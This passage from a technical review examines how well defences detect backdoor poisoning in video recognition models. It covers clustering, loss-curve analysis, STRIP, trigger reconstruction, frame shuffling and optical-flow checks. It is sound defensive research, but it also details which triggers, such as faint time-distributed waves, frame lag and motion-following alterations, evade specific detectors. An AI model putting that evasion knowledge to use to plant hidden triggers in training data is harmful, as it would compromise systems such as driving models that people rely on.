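Fine-tuning may have made detection harder. *ASSET* (2023), a study of detection under several kinds of training, reports that poisoned samples are harder to tell from clean ones in the features of a fine-tuned model than in those of a model trained from scratch. Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of human-action videos, but so did Zhao and colleagues, whose poisoned clips stood out clearly. None of the three video studies ran both clustering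 and spectral signatures on the same poisoned clips, so there is no fair comparison of the two methods.

### What is left after cleaning

At error rates like these, most flagged clips can be clean. Suppose a team has 10,000 clips, 10% of them poisoned, and its detector performs as activation clustering did on Hammoud and colleagues' patch trigger. It flags about 338 of the 1,000 poisoned clips and 1,283 of the 9,000 clean ones. Precision, the share of flagged clips that are poisoned, is 338 out of 1,621, or about 21%. A reviewer would have to check nearly five flagged clips, on average, to find one poisoned clip.

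If the team deletes every clip the detector flagged, 662 of the remaining 8,379 clips are poisoned, a rate of 7.9%. Li and colleagues' attack worked on two of four networks at a poisoning rate of 5%. They used a different trigger, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that lowering the rate from 10% to 7.9% would disable the backdoor.

Repeating the process would not help much. The team would need ten rounds of training and deletion to bring the rate below 1%, and by then it would have thrown away almost four-fifths of its clean clips. Even this assumes that the detector keeps the same error rates each round, which is optimistic because the remaining poison is what it has already missed.

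With frame lag, the detector flags none of the poisoned clips and 13.08% of the clean ones. Deleting the flagged clips leaves 1,000 poisoned clips in a set of about 8,823, which raises the poisoning rate from 10% to 11.3%.

### Recording how each clip is learned

A team can also track the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. Training software already calculates it, so saving it for each clip after every epoch, or pass through the training set, takes little extra work. When poisoned clips are mislabelled, the model may learn a strong trigger more easily than the content of a street scene. The loss on those clips may then fall sooner than the loss on clean ones, so a detector can flag clips with an unusually low loss in the first epochs.

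Whether this works depends on the network and the attack. At a 1% poisoning rate, only one of Li and colleagues' four networks learned the backdoor, so an early drop in loss seems unlikely to reveal the poison when training the other three. The poisoned clips would remain in the archive and could backdoor a more susceptible network that another team trains later.

Tracking the loss throughout training gives a detector more information. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues record every example's loss at the end of each epoch, ignore epochs in which the average loss spikes, and calculate an anomaly score from each example's loss curve. Their method needs some examples known to be clean.

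Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data*, remove that requirement. Their detector, Telltale, starts from the idea that the model is learning two tasks at once, the normal one and the backdoor, and that the losses on the two kinds of example behave differently over time. The raw curves overlap too much to separate, so Telltale processes them in three steps:

1. It discards the part of each curve from before the model converged, because the relative difference between clean and poisoned examples is larger afterwards.
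2. It converts the rest into a spectrum, which shows how much of the curve's movement is slow drift and how much is rapid fluctuation.
3. It groups the spectra with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and does not need to know in advance how many there are.

Clean data should form only one cluster, but k-means would always produce two. Across all their experiments, Gao and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false alarm rate of no more than 0.61%. In the example of 10,000 clips, those rates would leave about 45 poisoned clips in the cleaned set, or 0.5% of it, and about 95% of the flagged clips would be poisoned.

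Gao and colleagues did not obtain these results on video; their slides list images, audio and text as the kinds of data they tested. The slides also show that the early-loss rule can fail on images, since those poisoned with the clean-label attack Narcissus did not always have a lower loss in the first epochs. Telltale still detected 96% of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.61%. The loss curves on the slides come from a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. If the detection result comes from the same set, Telltale found 24 of the 25 and also flagged about 305 clean images. Precision would be only 7%, but discarding those clean images would remove only about 0.6% of the training set.

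Short training runs and random sampling could make Telltale harder to use on video. Video models often train for few epochs because each one takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues trained for ten. If a model converges after five, the remaining five loss values give a very coarse spectrum, so a team would probably have to train for longer. With random sampling, a recording's trigger may reach the model only in some epochs, which alone would make the recording's loss fluctuate. This could hide the pattern Telltale detects, or it could make poisoned recordings easier to spot because their loss is more erratic, and only an experiment on poisoned video could show which.

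Such an experiment would be worthwhile because a loss curve doesn't depend on class labels. Gao and colleagues also tested Telltale on regression, where a model predicts a number. Models that predict a pedestrian's path or the next frames of a driving scene have no classes for activation clustering to split, but they still produce a loss for every training clip.

### Learning features before labels

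Decoupled training, or DBD, is meant to prevent the backdoor rather than find the poisoned clips. The original method (Huang et al., 2022) has three stages. The main part of the network first learns features without labels, so a false label cannot tie the trigger to the target class. The final layers then learn to assign labels while the features stay fixed. Finally, the whole network trains further on the examples whose labels look most credible.

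Li and colleagues tried a shortened version on UCF-101, leaving out the last stage to save computing time. They trained the SlowFast network for five epochs to predict the angle by which a video had been rotated, then trained its final layers on the labels for another five. On the time-distributed trigger, the attack success rate fell only from 97.9% to 97.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 41.9%.

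Results for the other triggers show that this failure, too, had little to do with time. With the plain patch, attack success rose from 98.6% to 99.7% and accuracy dropped to 31.8%. Attack success fell only for the warp and the fine-texture trigger, to 50.1% and 68.7%, and in both cases the model still lost more than 35 points of accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that video models and datasets are too complex for the method.

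Their shortcut may also have contributed to the failure. It omitted the stage that sorts credible examples from doubtful ones, which is the part of DBD that comes closest to detecting poisoned clips. The rotation exercise could also have taught the network to detect the patch. The white square always starts in the top right corner and ends up in a different corner after each quarter turn, so the network could easily work out the angle by finding the square. This reduced version failed, but a team with more computing power can't assume that the full version would fail too.

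### How far to trust tests of defences

The detectors in this section come from research on other kinds of data, and researchers often test them under easy conditions. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of ordinary photographs. About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get round it. Only around 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, which matters a great deal for video. Li and colleagues ran activation clustering on just one class to save computing time.

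Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences themselves, on images only. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, they measured how often attacks still succeeded after a team had applied spectral signatures. The figures are averages over several attacks and networks:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate after spectral signatures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 95.3% |

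These results are far less encouraging than Zhao and colleagues' 28 out of 30. The attacks themselves probably account for part of the rise, since more poison usually makes a backdoor stronger. Class sizes also matter. With 100 equal classes, mislabelled images outnumber genuine ones in the target class once the poisoning rate passes about 1%, and spectral signatures then wrongly give the genuine images the highest scores. Zhao and colleagues kept the poison at 30% of the class and removed the right number of clips.

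The review used each defence's default settings, which Abad and colleagues acknowledge probably understates what some defences can do. A new dataset can also have a large effect. Metasift, a defence that works before training, performed best on ImageNet-1K, where it cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. With the same settings on CIFAR-100, it left the model about 12% accurate. Li and colleagues also took their settings from the original image papers, including the 0.1 threshold for activation clustering, so their results may reflect those settings as much as the methods.

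Nearly all these tests also involve a single attack. Alex and colleagues call this unrealistic for models that train on data from the internet, because several attackers may tamper with the same collection. If two attackers choose the same target class, that class contains three groups of clips. K-means will still return two groups, and a single direction v may reveal only one of the triggers.

Chance variation is another reason for caution. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. The video studies give one figure for each trigger, with no range. Activation clustering could be especially unstable because a class is either flagged or cleared at the silhouette threshold, so a slightly different training run can clear a group that was flagged before. A team with enough resources should train at least twice and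 check whether the same clips are flagged each time.

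## Perturbing clips and reconstructing triggers

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the trigger works on many different clips, so the model has to react to it whatever else is on screen. A defender can test for this by altering a suspect clip many times and checking whether the prediction stays the same. The defender can also start from the model and search for a pattern that pushes almost any clip into the same class.

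### How STRIP works

*STRIP* (2019) introduced a blending test for images arriving at a model already in use. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended it to text and sound. Applied to video, it works like this:

1. Make N copies of the suspect clip. Gao, Kim and colleagues used 100.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean clip, as in a double exposure.
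3. Run the blends through the model and record the probability it gives each class.
4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how unsure the model is, and take the average.
5. Flag the clip if the average falls below a threshold.

If yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for blend n, then the entropy of that blend and the average over all the blends are

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

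H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one class. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, at 1.58 for three classes and 6.66 for the 101 classes of UCF-101.

Take a model with three classes and two blends per clip:

| Clip | Clear road | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, blend 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Clean, blend 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
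| Triggered, blend 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Triggered, blend 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The clean clip averages 1.43 and the triggered clip 0.37, so any threshold between the two separates them. A team can set the threshold using only clean clips. If it has 2,000 of them and accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest average.

The formula's weakness is that it ignores which class the model predicts. If the model is 98% sure of "clear road" for one blend and 98% sure of "cyclist" for the next, both entropies are 0.16 and STRIP flags the clip, even though the prediction changed completely. Counting how often the top class changes would reveal the change.

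Gao, Kim and colleagues report that STRIP raised no false alarms and missed no triggered images on two datasets of small images. They also tested it on a published backdoored model whose trigger worked slightly less often, 97.44% of the time. On that model, STRIP missed 7.3% of the triggered images at a false alarm rate of 3%. They conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect.

The number of classes also matters. On film reviews with only two classes, positive and negative, the text version of the test missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at the same false alarm rate. When Gao, Kim and colleagues drew the replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class, the miss rate fell to 2.05%. A video model with few classes might benefit from a similar change, such as blending suspected "clear road" clips only with clips of cyclists and pedestrians.

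### Using it on training clips

Because the model may have memorised some of its training clips, a threshold set on new clips could produce too many false alarms. The team could instead set it on trusted clips that were part of the training set.

With more compute, the team can divide the archive into five parts and train five models, each on four of the parts. It then tests every clip with the model that didn't train on it. If the poison is spread evenly, each model still trains on about four-fifths of it and will probably learn the backdoor, so the conditions are close to those STRIP was designed for.

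Unlike a camera feed, training clips come with labels, which helps because a cluster of low-entropy clips under one label is more suspicious than the same number scattered across the archive. Some classes are easy to recognise, though, so the team should compare each class with trusted clips of that class. STRIP doesn't depend on the label being false, so in principle it can also find clean-label poisoning.

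### STRIP on poisoned video

Li and colleagues ran STRIP on test clips, using SlowFast networks trained on poisoned UCF-101. They set the threshold to give a 15% false alarm rate. The last column of the table shows how closely the most altered part of the frame resembles the original, with 1 meaning identical.

| Trigger (name in the papers) | Detection rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 93.5% | 0.17 |
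| Blended picture (Blend) | 96.8% | 0.43 or 0.51 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 98.8% | 0.43 or 0.51 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 24.5% | 0.84 |
| Fine texture (FTrojan) | 24.9% | 0.98 |
| Time-distributed | 25.7% | 0.97 |

The paper gives the similarity scores for the blended picture and the stripes twice, with the two values swapped.

Flagging 15% of clips at random would catch about 15% of the triggered ones, so 25.7% is a poor result. In the earlier example with 50 poisoned clips among 1,000, a detector with these rates would find about 13 of the 50 and flag about 142 clean clips.

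Low visibility explains the STRIP results at least as well as distribution over time does. The warp and the fine texture evaded STRIP just as well as the time-distributed trigger did, even though Li and colleagues put them into each frame separately. All three triggers are hard to see, and Li and colleagues also describe these results in terms of visibility. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a strong time-distributed trigger with an equally strong static one, and then comparing faint versions of both.

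Blending itself may be why faint triggers escape. If x(t) is the suspect clip, δw(t) the faint wave added to it and z(t) the clean clip, an equal blend is

½x(t) + ½δw(t) + ½z(t)

Blending halves the wave's strength but keeps its shape. At half strength, the wave may be too weak for the model to detect, although a white patch would still be obvious. Li and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often when the added wave was weaker. The warp may also fail, because it works by distorting the picture and half of the blended picture is undistorted.

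Hammoud and colleagues also tested STRIP on UCF-101, and it could detect their fine-texture trigger. Their version succeeded on 99.34% of triggered clips and Li and colleagues' on 83.4%, which fits the rule that stronger attacks are easier to catch. The rule has limits, because the time-distributed trigger succeeded 97.9% of the time and STRIP still missed most clips that carried it. Detection probably depends on how well the trigger works after blending, which the ordinary attack success rate doesn't measure.

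For natural-artefact triggers, Hammoud and colleagues found that poisoned and clean clips had very similar entropies, so no threshold would reliably separate them. My best explanation is that blending removes the artefact that acts as the trigger.

When a lagging clip is blended with a moving clean clip, its repeated frames no longer match, because the clean clip changes from frame to frame. Similarly, a sharp clip adds fine detail to a blurred one. Blending with a single still image would keep the repeated frames identical and might expose the lag, but this is untested.

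STRIP also needs class probabilities, which models that generate video don't produce. *BadAction* (2026) tested two detectors designed for diffusion models, a common type of generator, on an interactive video generator in which the trigger is an action. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, UFID found 18 of 100 backdoored samples and T2IShield found 50.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and TABOR examine a finished model with the help of some clean clips. For each class c, they search for a pattern p that makes the model assign clean clips to c while keeping the pattern small. In simplified form, the search minimises

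average loss of f(x + p) on label c + λ · size(p)

where f is the model, x a clean clip and λ the penalty for a large pattern. Without a backdoor, turning every clip into "clear road" should take a large change, since the pattern has to overwhelm all the cyclists and pedestrians. With a backdoor, a small one may be enough.

The tools then look for a class whose pattern is unusually small. Li and colleagues took the reciprocal of each pattern's size, r = 1/size, and calculated

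score = |r − median of all r| / median distance from that median

Suppose the patterns for five classes cover 50, 400, 500, 500 and 625 pixels. The reciprocals are 0.0200, 0.0025, 0.0020, 0.0020 and 0.0016, with a median of 0.0020. The median distance from that value is 0.0004, so the class with the 50-pixel pattern scores 0.0180/0.0004 = 45. No other class scores above 1.25. Li and colleagues treated any score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

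Their scores for the true target class were:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Blended picture | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Stripes | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| Warp | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| Fine texture | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Time-distributed | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

According to the paper's summary, the tools detected every attack except the time-distributed one. But TABOR also missed the fine texture, which scored 1.9, below the threshold of 2. PT-RED came fairly close to flagging the time-distributed trigger and only just flagged the stripes. The paper gives scores only for the true target class, so readers can't tell how many clean classes would have exceeded 2 or whether a lower threshold would have been practical.

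STRIP missed three-quarters of the warped clips, but all three reconstruction tools gave the target class a very high score, so running more than one kind of test can help.

How the tools measure size may have contributed to their failure on the time-distributed trigger. Neural Cleanse and TABOR counted the altered values, and a faint wave alters nearly all of them. PT-RED measured the overall strength of the change, which suits a faint, widespread pattern better, and it gave the highest of the three scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the blended picture also covers the frame and Neural Cleanse flagged it easily.

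### From a suspect class to suspect clips

Even a successful reconstruction identifies only a class, and the team still has to find the poisoned clips in it. They can search that class's clips for the reconstructed pattern, but the pattern may not look much like the real trigger.

Li and colleagues' attempt to repair the models gives some indirect evidence of how closely the patterns from PT-RED matched the real triggers. They added the patterns to 30% of a set of clean clips, kept the correct labels and trained the models further. If a pattern closely matched the real trigger, this should have taught the model to ignore both. Attack success fell to 1.1% for the warp and 0.7% for the fine texture, but only to 49.3% for the patch and 84.9% for the blended picture. It stayed at 97.9% for the time-distributed trigger. PT-RED had correctly identified the target class for the patch and the blended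 picture, so a pattern can apparently reveal the target class and still differ a good deal from the trigger.

A small pattern doesn't prove poisoning either, since it may also fool a clean model. The patch that Zhao and colleagues computed from a clean model fooled that model 61.1% of the time before they poisoned anything. A team with a second model trained on trusted data can test the pattern on that model too. A pattern that works only on the suspect model is much better evidence of a backdoor. *Temporal Poisoning* includes a similar control, in which retimed event-camera recordings made a clean model choose the target class at most 1.18% of the time.

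### The cost of searching through time

The search for a trigger is 32 times larger for a 32-frame clip than for a single image, and the tools repeat it for every class. To save computing time, Li and colleagues reconstructed triggers for only the first ten of UCF-101's 101 classes, which included the true target class. A team that didn't know the target would have to search all 101 classes, about ten times as many.

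UNICORN, a more general method, also tries to learn the kind of transformation the attacker used. Li and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for video. They also argue that knowing the attacker altered the clip's frequencies wouldn't help much, because there are infinitely many possible frequencies. This seems too pessimistic for a digital clip, because a clip with a fixed number of values can be written as a sum of the same number of waves, so a search over frequencies is no larger than a search over pixels.

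The search space could be much smaller if the defender tried only slow, coarse waves. Eight waves in time, 32 across the height and 32 across the width, in three colours, give 24,576 values, fewer than for a single image. This smaller search might work because Li and colleagues observed "collateral damage", in which frequencies lower than the attacker's also activated the backdoor. But they varied the frequency along only one axis and kept the attacker's choices along the other two, so a search that has to guess all three could still fail.

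### Shuffling, dropping and reversing frames

Abbasi and colleagues argue that video tasks need defences that take time into account. One way that takes little compute is to change the order of a clip's frames and run the model again.

Shuffling a clip's frames leaves a static trigger intact but should break one distributed over time. If the trigger is a wave that averages zero over 32 frames, a random shuffle leaves on average 1/31 of its squared strength, about 3%, in the original wave. The rest scatters over other frequencies, some of which might still activate the backdoor because of collateral damage.

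Reversing the frames is a weaker probe for this trigger, because playing a wave backwards keeps its frequency and can change only the position of its peaks. Dropping every second frame doubles a slow wave's frequency per frame, and can turn a flicker that alternates every frame into a constant. Li and colleagues' attack still worked with half the frames dropped, but they dropped them before training, so the model learned the shortened trigger. Their result doesn't show what happens when a defender drops frames after training.

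The best evidence on shuffling comes from adversarial attacks, which alter a clip to fool a trained model without poisoning its training data. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested four networks on 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that all four had classified correctly. The attack reduced their accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Shuffling the frames of the attacked clips brought three of the four networks back above 50%, and I3D and SlowFast classified these shuffled clips almost as accurately as shuffled clean ones.

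Static patterns seem more robust. In *FeatureFool*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) copied one adversarial pattern into every frame and reported that the attack withstood temporal shuffling.

Neither study tested backdoors. Hwang and colleagues fitted each adversarial pattern to one clip, frame by frame, while a model learns a backdoor from many clips. A trigger spread across frames may therefore tolerate more disruption than their results suggest.

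Clean clips can also change label when their frames are perturbed. When Hwang and colleagues replaced every frame of a clean clip with a copy of one frame, the networks still recognised between 62.3% and 69.4% of the clips. Shuffling all the frames lowered recognition less. These networks evidently rely heavily on objects and backgrounds, but flagging every clip whose label changes when frozen would flag about a third of the clean ones. A static trigger is no easier to detect this way, because clips that contain one keep their labels when frozen, and so do most clean clips.

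The problem is worse when the label depends on motion. Hwang and colleagues made an artificial set of clips whose eight classes differed only in the direction of movement. After complete shuffling, accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many driving labels also depend on motion. When the frames run backwards, a car pulling away looks like a car reversing, so a change in the predicted label may only mean that the model is working properly.

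The model's new label may be more informative than the fact that the label changed. In mislabelled poisoning, if a clip labelled "clear road" actually shows a cyclist, the model should predict "cyclist" once the trigger breaks, and a reviewer can watch the clip to check. In clean-label poisoning, the clip does show a clear road, so the model may predict "clear road" with or without the trigger. Shuffling is therefore unlikely to find clean-label poison in a training set, even if it completely destroys the trigger.

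If a trigger occupies only one frame, a team could remove each frame in turn and check whether the label changes. But some clean models also depend on a single frame. In *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues (2026) compared object detectors that stack frames like extra colour channels with detectors that process time explicitly. When they removed the frame in which the detector had to find the object, the stacked models' performance collapsed, while the other models could still use earlier frames. They did not test backdoors, but their results suggest that this test would cause many false alarms on a stacked model and fewer on one that combines information over time.

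## Comparing each frame with its neighbours

Before training, a team can compare neighbouring frames by using software to predict each frame from the previous one and measuring the error. No published filter for poisoned training clips appears to work this way, and none of the eight defences that Li and colleagues tested compares neighbouring frames. The expected effects of triggers below are therefore inferences from how triggers change the picture. The measured results come from other problems, mainly detecting adversarial frames, which an attacker alters to fool a trained model.

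### From frame difference to clip score

Let Iₜ(p) be the brightness of point p in frame t, on a scale from 0 to 255. The simplest comparison is the frame difference:

Dₜ(p) = |Iₜ(p) − Iₜ₋₁(p)|

This is zero wherever nothing changes, but when the camera moves it is large almost everywhere. Optical flow removes most of that effect. For each point p in frame t, software estimates the displacement u(p) since the previous frame. It then predicts the new frame by looking up the brightness at the point's old position, and the warping residual is whatever the prediction gets wrong:

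Îₜ(p) = Iₜ₋₁(p − u(p))

Rₜ(p) = Iₜ(p) − Îₜ(p)

The root mean square (RMS) of the residual gives one number per frame:

eₜ = √(average of Rₜ(p)² over all points)

To turn these numbers into a score for the clip, a team can use the largest eₜ, which is sensitive to a single disturbed frame, or the average, which is sensitive to a disturbance that lasts. Dividing the largest eₜ by the median adjusts for clips that are hard to predict throughout, such as footage of a busy street.

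The prediction assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves and that it was visible in the previous frame. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) describes the first as a basic assumption of optical flow algorithms. The second fails when a car drives off and uncovers a strip of road that was hidden in the previous frame, so the residual there can be large even in a clean clip.

Here is a row of six pixels from a turning camera, which shifts the scene one pixel to the right between frames. In the second clip, a white patch covers pixel 4 in both frames. Differences and residuals are absolute values.

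| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clip, frame 1 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Clean clip, frame 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Frame difference | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Warping residual | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched clip, frame 1 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 255 | 120 | 140 |
| Patched clip, frame 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 255 | 100 | 120 |
| Frame difference | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
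| Warping residual | – | 0 | 0 | 175 | 155 | 0 |

Pixel 1 has no residual because its content has just entered the frame. Over the other five pixels, e is 0 for the clean clip and about 105 for the patched clip.

Real software would probably produce a smaller residual. The table assumes that every point moves with the scene, but a flow estimator searches for whatever displacement makes the two frames match. It could assign the patch zero motion, which would reduce the residual at pixel 4 to zero and leave an error only at pixel 5, where the scene emerges from behind the patch. The trigger would still appear in the motion map as a small region that stands still while everything around it moves, so a team should inspect the flow as well as the residual.

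### What each trigger should do to the score

A fixed patch raises the score only when the scene moves, as in the example, but a jumping patch always raises it, both where it leaves and where it lands. The white square in Li and colleagues' comparison covers about 0.9% of the frame. If it jumped and changed each pixel in both places by 150 grey levels, eₜ would rise to about 20 in an otherwise perfectly predicted frame, but would exceed 110 if measured only in a 28 by 28 pixel window around the patch. Scoring small windows and keeping the highest value is therefore better than averaging over the whole frame.

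Frame lag, by contrast, produces a residual close to zero because a repeated frame is easy to predict. A rule that flags only high scores would miss it, so the team also needs a lower limit. It should look for a near-zero difference followed by a larger jump than usual, when the recording catches up. If the camera and scene are still, a repeated frame will look much like a new one, although sensor noise normally makes two genuine frames differ slightly. Compressing the file again can make that difference harder to detect.

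Motion blur and compression damage should raise the residual twice, once when the fault begins and once when it ends. Between those moments, one damaged frame may predict the next quite well, which would keep the residual low. The problem is worse with a static warp, because it distorts every frame alike and the flow estimator can account for much of the distortion as motion.

A colour change over the whole frame breaks the assumption of constant brightness at every pixel. The signed average of the residual is more useful than eₜ for detecting such a change, because random errors largely cancel over 50,000 pixels while a shift of one grey level does not. However, *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021), which studies attacks on models after training, notes that uniform colour offsets also occur naturally when the lighting or scene changes. A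 sudden shift in one frame is therefore weak evidence of poisoning by itself.

### How strong is the time-distributed trigger?

Li and colleagues give a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 41.6 decibels for their time-distributed trigger. PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value with the RMS change e:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

so e = 255 / 10^(41.6/20) ≈ 2.1

The most altered part of the frame changes by an average of only 2.1 grey levels out of 255. Li and colleagues measured PSNR separately in windows of 28 by 28 pixels, because a small white patch hardly affects an average over the whole frame. They averaged each window's value over the test set and reported the lowest. The mean over all windows is 42.9 decibels, or 1.8 grey levels, and the least altered window has 46.5 decibels, or 1.2 grey levels.

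Another value in the same comparison looks wrong. The white patch gets 36.3 decibels in its worst window, which implies an RMS change of only 3.9 grey levels. The patch covers more than half of that window, and painting that much of an ordinary scene white should change it far more. The value for the time-distributed trigger is more plausible because the paper's attack settings imply an average change of roughly 1.7 grey levels under the usual scaling of the transform.

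For comparison, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019) measured in *AdvIT* how well warped earlier frames predicted real ones. The average RMS error ranged from 0.045 to 0.130, depending on the task and on how far back the earlier frame was. They do not state the scale, but it probably runs from 0 to 1, which would put the error between 11 and 33 grey levels. Part of this error comes from random noise that their method deliberately adds to the optical flow.

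A wave of 2.1 grey levels that reversed sign in every frame would add at most 4.2 to the residual. Because the squares of independent errors add, this would raise a baseline of 11.5 only to √(11.5² + 4.2²) ≈ 12.2. The baseline varied by about 1.5 in that experiment, so a rise of 0.7 would not stand out. A slower wave would add even less, because neighbouring frames would contain nearly the same alteration and subtraction would remove most of it.

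Camera noise also hides the trigger. Noise differs from frame to frame, so a camera whose noise averages 1.5 grey levels would leave a residual of 2.1 even if the flow were perfect. Noise depends on the light and the sensor, and the check would work best on a bright, still, uncompressed recording. In ordinary footage, the residual of one clip is very unlikely to reveal this trigger. The remaining option is to pool many clips so that the noise averages out.

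### Comparing outputs instead of pixels

Xiao and colleagues also measured the prediction error on adversarial frames, and it was almost the same as on clean ones. On segmentation it was 0.045 for both, and on estimating human poses it was 0.098 for clean frames and 0.101 for attacked ones. The pixel residual would have been nearly useless as a detector. AdvIT, the method they presented at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision, works because it compares what a model makes of the frames:

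1. It estimates the optical flow between the current frame and each of the previous k frames.
2. It adds a little random noise to the flow and warps each previous frame into a prediction of the current one, called a pseudo-frame.
3. It runs the model on the real frame and on the pseudo-frames.
4. It flags the real frame if the outputs disagree too much.

The measure of disagreement depends on the task. For object detection, Xiao and colleagues take each box found in the pseudo-frame, find the box in the real frame that overlaps it most, and average the overlaps. For action recognition, they replace the whole clip with pseudo-frames and compare the two sets of class probabilities, P and P̂, using

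disagreement = Σ P log(P / P̂) + Σ P̂ log(P̂ / P)

which is zero when the sets are identical.

They report a detection rate above 95% across segmentation, pose estimation, object detection and action recognition. Their detailed results use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 100% in every setting on segmentation and never below 97% on the other two tasks in that comparison.

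The attack's strength made a difference on object detection. The columns give the permitted change to each pixel in grey levels:

| Previous frames used | 2 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.15% |

Using more frames helped, but stronger attacks were harder to detect, whereas a check on pixels would detect them more easily. Xiao and colleagues don't explain why. A weak adversarial pattern may lose its effect when warping shifts it slightly, while a strong one still works.

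That would make backdoors harder to detect, because a trigger has to work on many different clips and is likely to survive a slight shift. If a white patch appears in every frame, the pseudo-frame contains it too, so the model gives both versions the target class and AdvIT finds them consistent. The version of AdvIT for action recognition could miss even a patch that appears in only one frame. Warping that frame to predict the next one carries the patch along, so the clip made of pseudo-frames still contains the trigger, one frame later. Replacing a single frame at a time would avoid this, but would require running the model once for every frame.

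Other detectors also depend on a clean neighbouring frame. *PAT* (2021) reconstructs a frame from the ones on either side, which assumes a reasonable frame rate and small, continuous motion. It also trains a network to recognise artificial disturbances. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) uses the consistency of adjacent frames to detect adversarial videos, then tries to remove the disturbance. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, object that AdvIT has no such repair step. The missing step matters little for a training archive, because the team can set a suspicious clip aside.

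*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) applies the idea to driving. Its method, ADAV, looks for patches that make a detector miss objects. It compares the detector's output with its output half a second earlier. The average squared difference was 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when one of them contained a patch, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 4.7. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a threshold of 37 would flag about 3% of clean pairs and miss about 2% of patched ones. But ADAV assumes that the earlier frame is clean, which makes sense for a car approaching a patch on the road. A training clip that contains the trigger in every frame has no clean frame to compare with.

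AdvIT is at least practical to run. Xiao and colleagues report a running time of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. If that is per frame, checking 10,000 clips of 32 frames each would take about 3 to 36 hours on similar hardware.

### Alterations that follow the motion

An alteration that moves with an object looks like part of its surface. Its brightness stays constant and it remains visible, so it satisfies both assumptions of the warping check. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* uses such alterations to protect people from deepfakes. It hypothesises that a disturbance made for one frame can follow the optical flow into neighbouring frames and remain effective. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) attacks already trained models with altered videos whose frames closely match the originals in appearance and structure, and whose motion stays highly consistent. Neither study planted a backdoor, but both suggest that tampering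 doesn't necessarily make video less smooth.

Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about AdvIT and report that the detection rate stayed almost the same. In their formula for this attack, the attacker could alter the current frame but not the earlier ones, and so could influence the pseudo-frames only by misleading the flow estimator. But someone who supplies a training clip controls every frame in it. The result is therefore good evidence that AdvIT can detect a late change to a live video stream, but little evidence that it can detect tampering in a file prepared in advance.

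Attackers can also target the flow estimator itself. In *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, Koren, Talker and colleagues corrupted the estimated motion of vehicles by altering images from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, by an average of about one grey level. In one example, a car moving right appeared to move left. A plain attack also disturbed the estimated motion of the surroundings, which made it easier to notice. When they added a term that kept the surroundings stable, the error there fell by 35% on average, while the attack's effect on the vehicles hardly changed.

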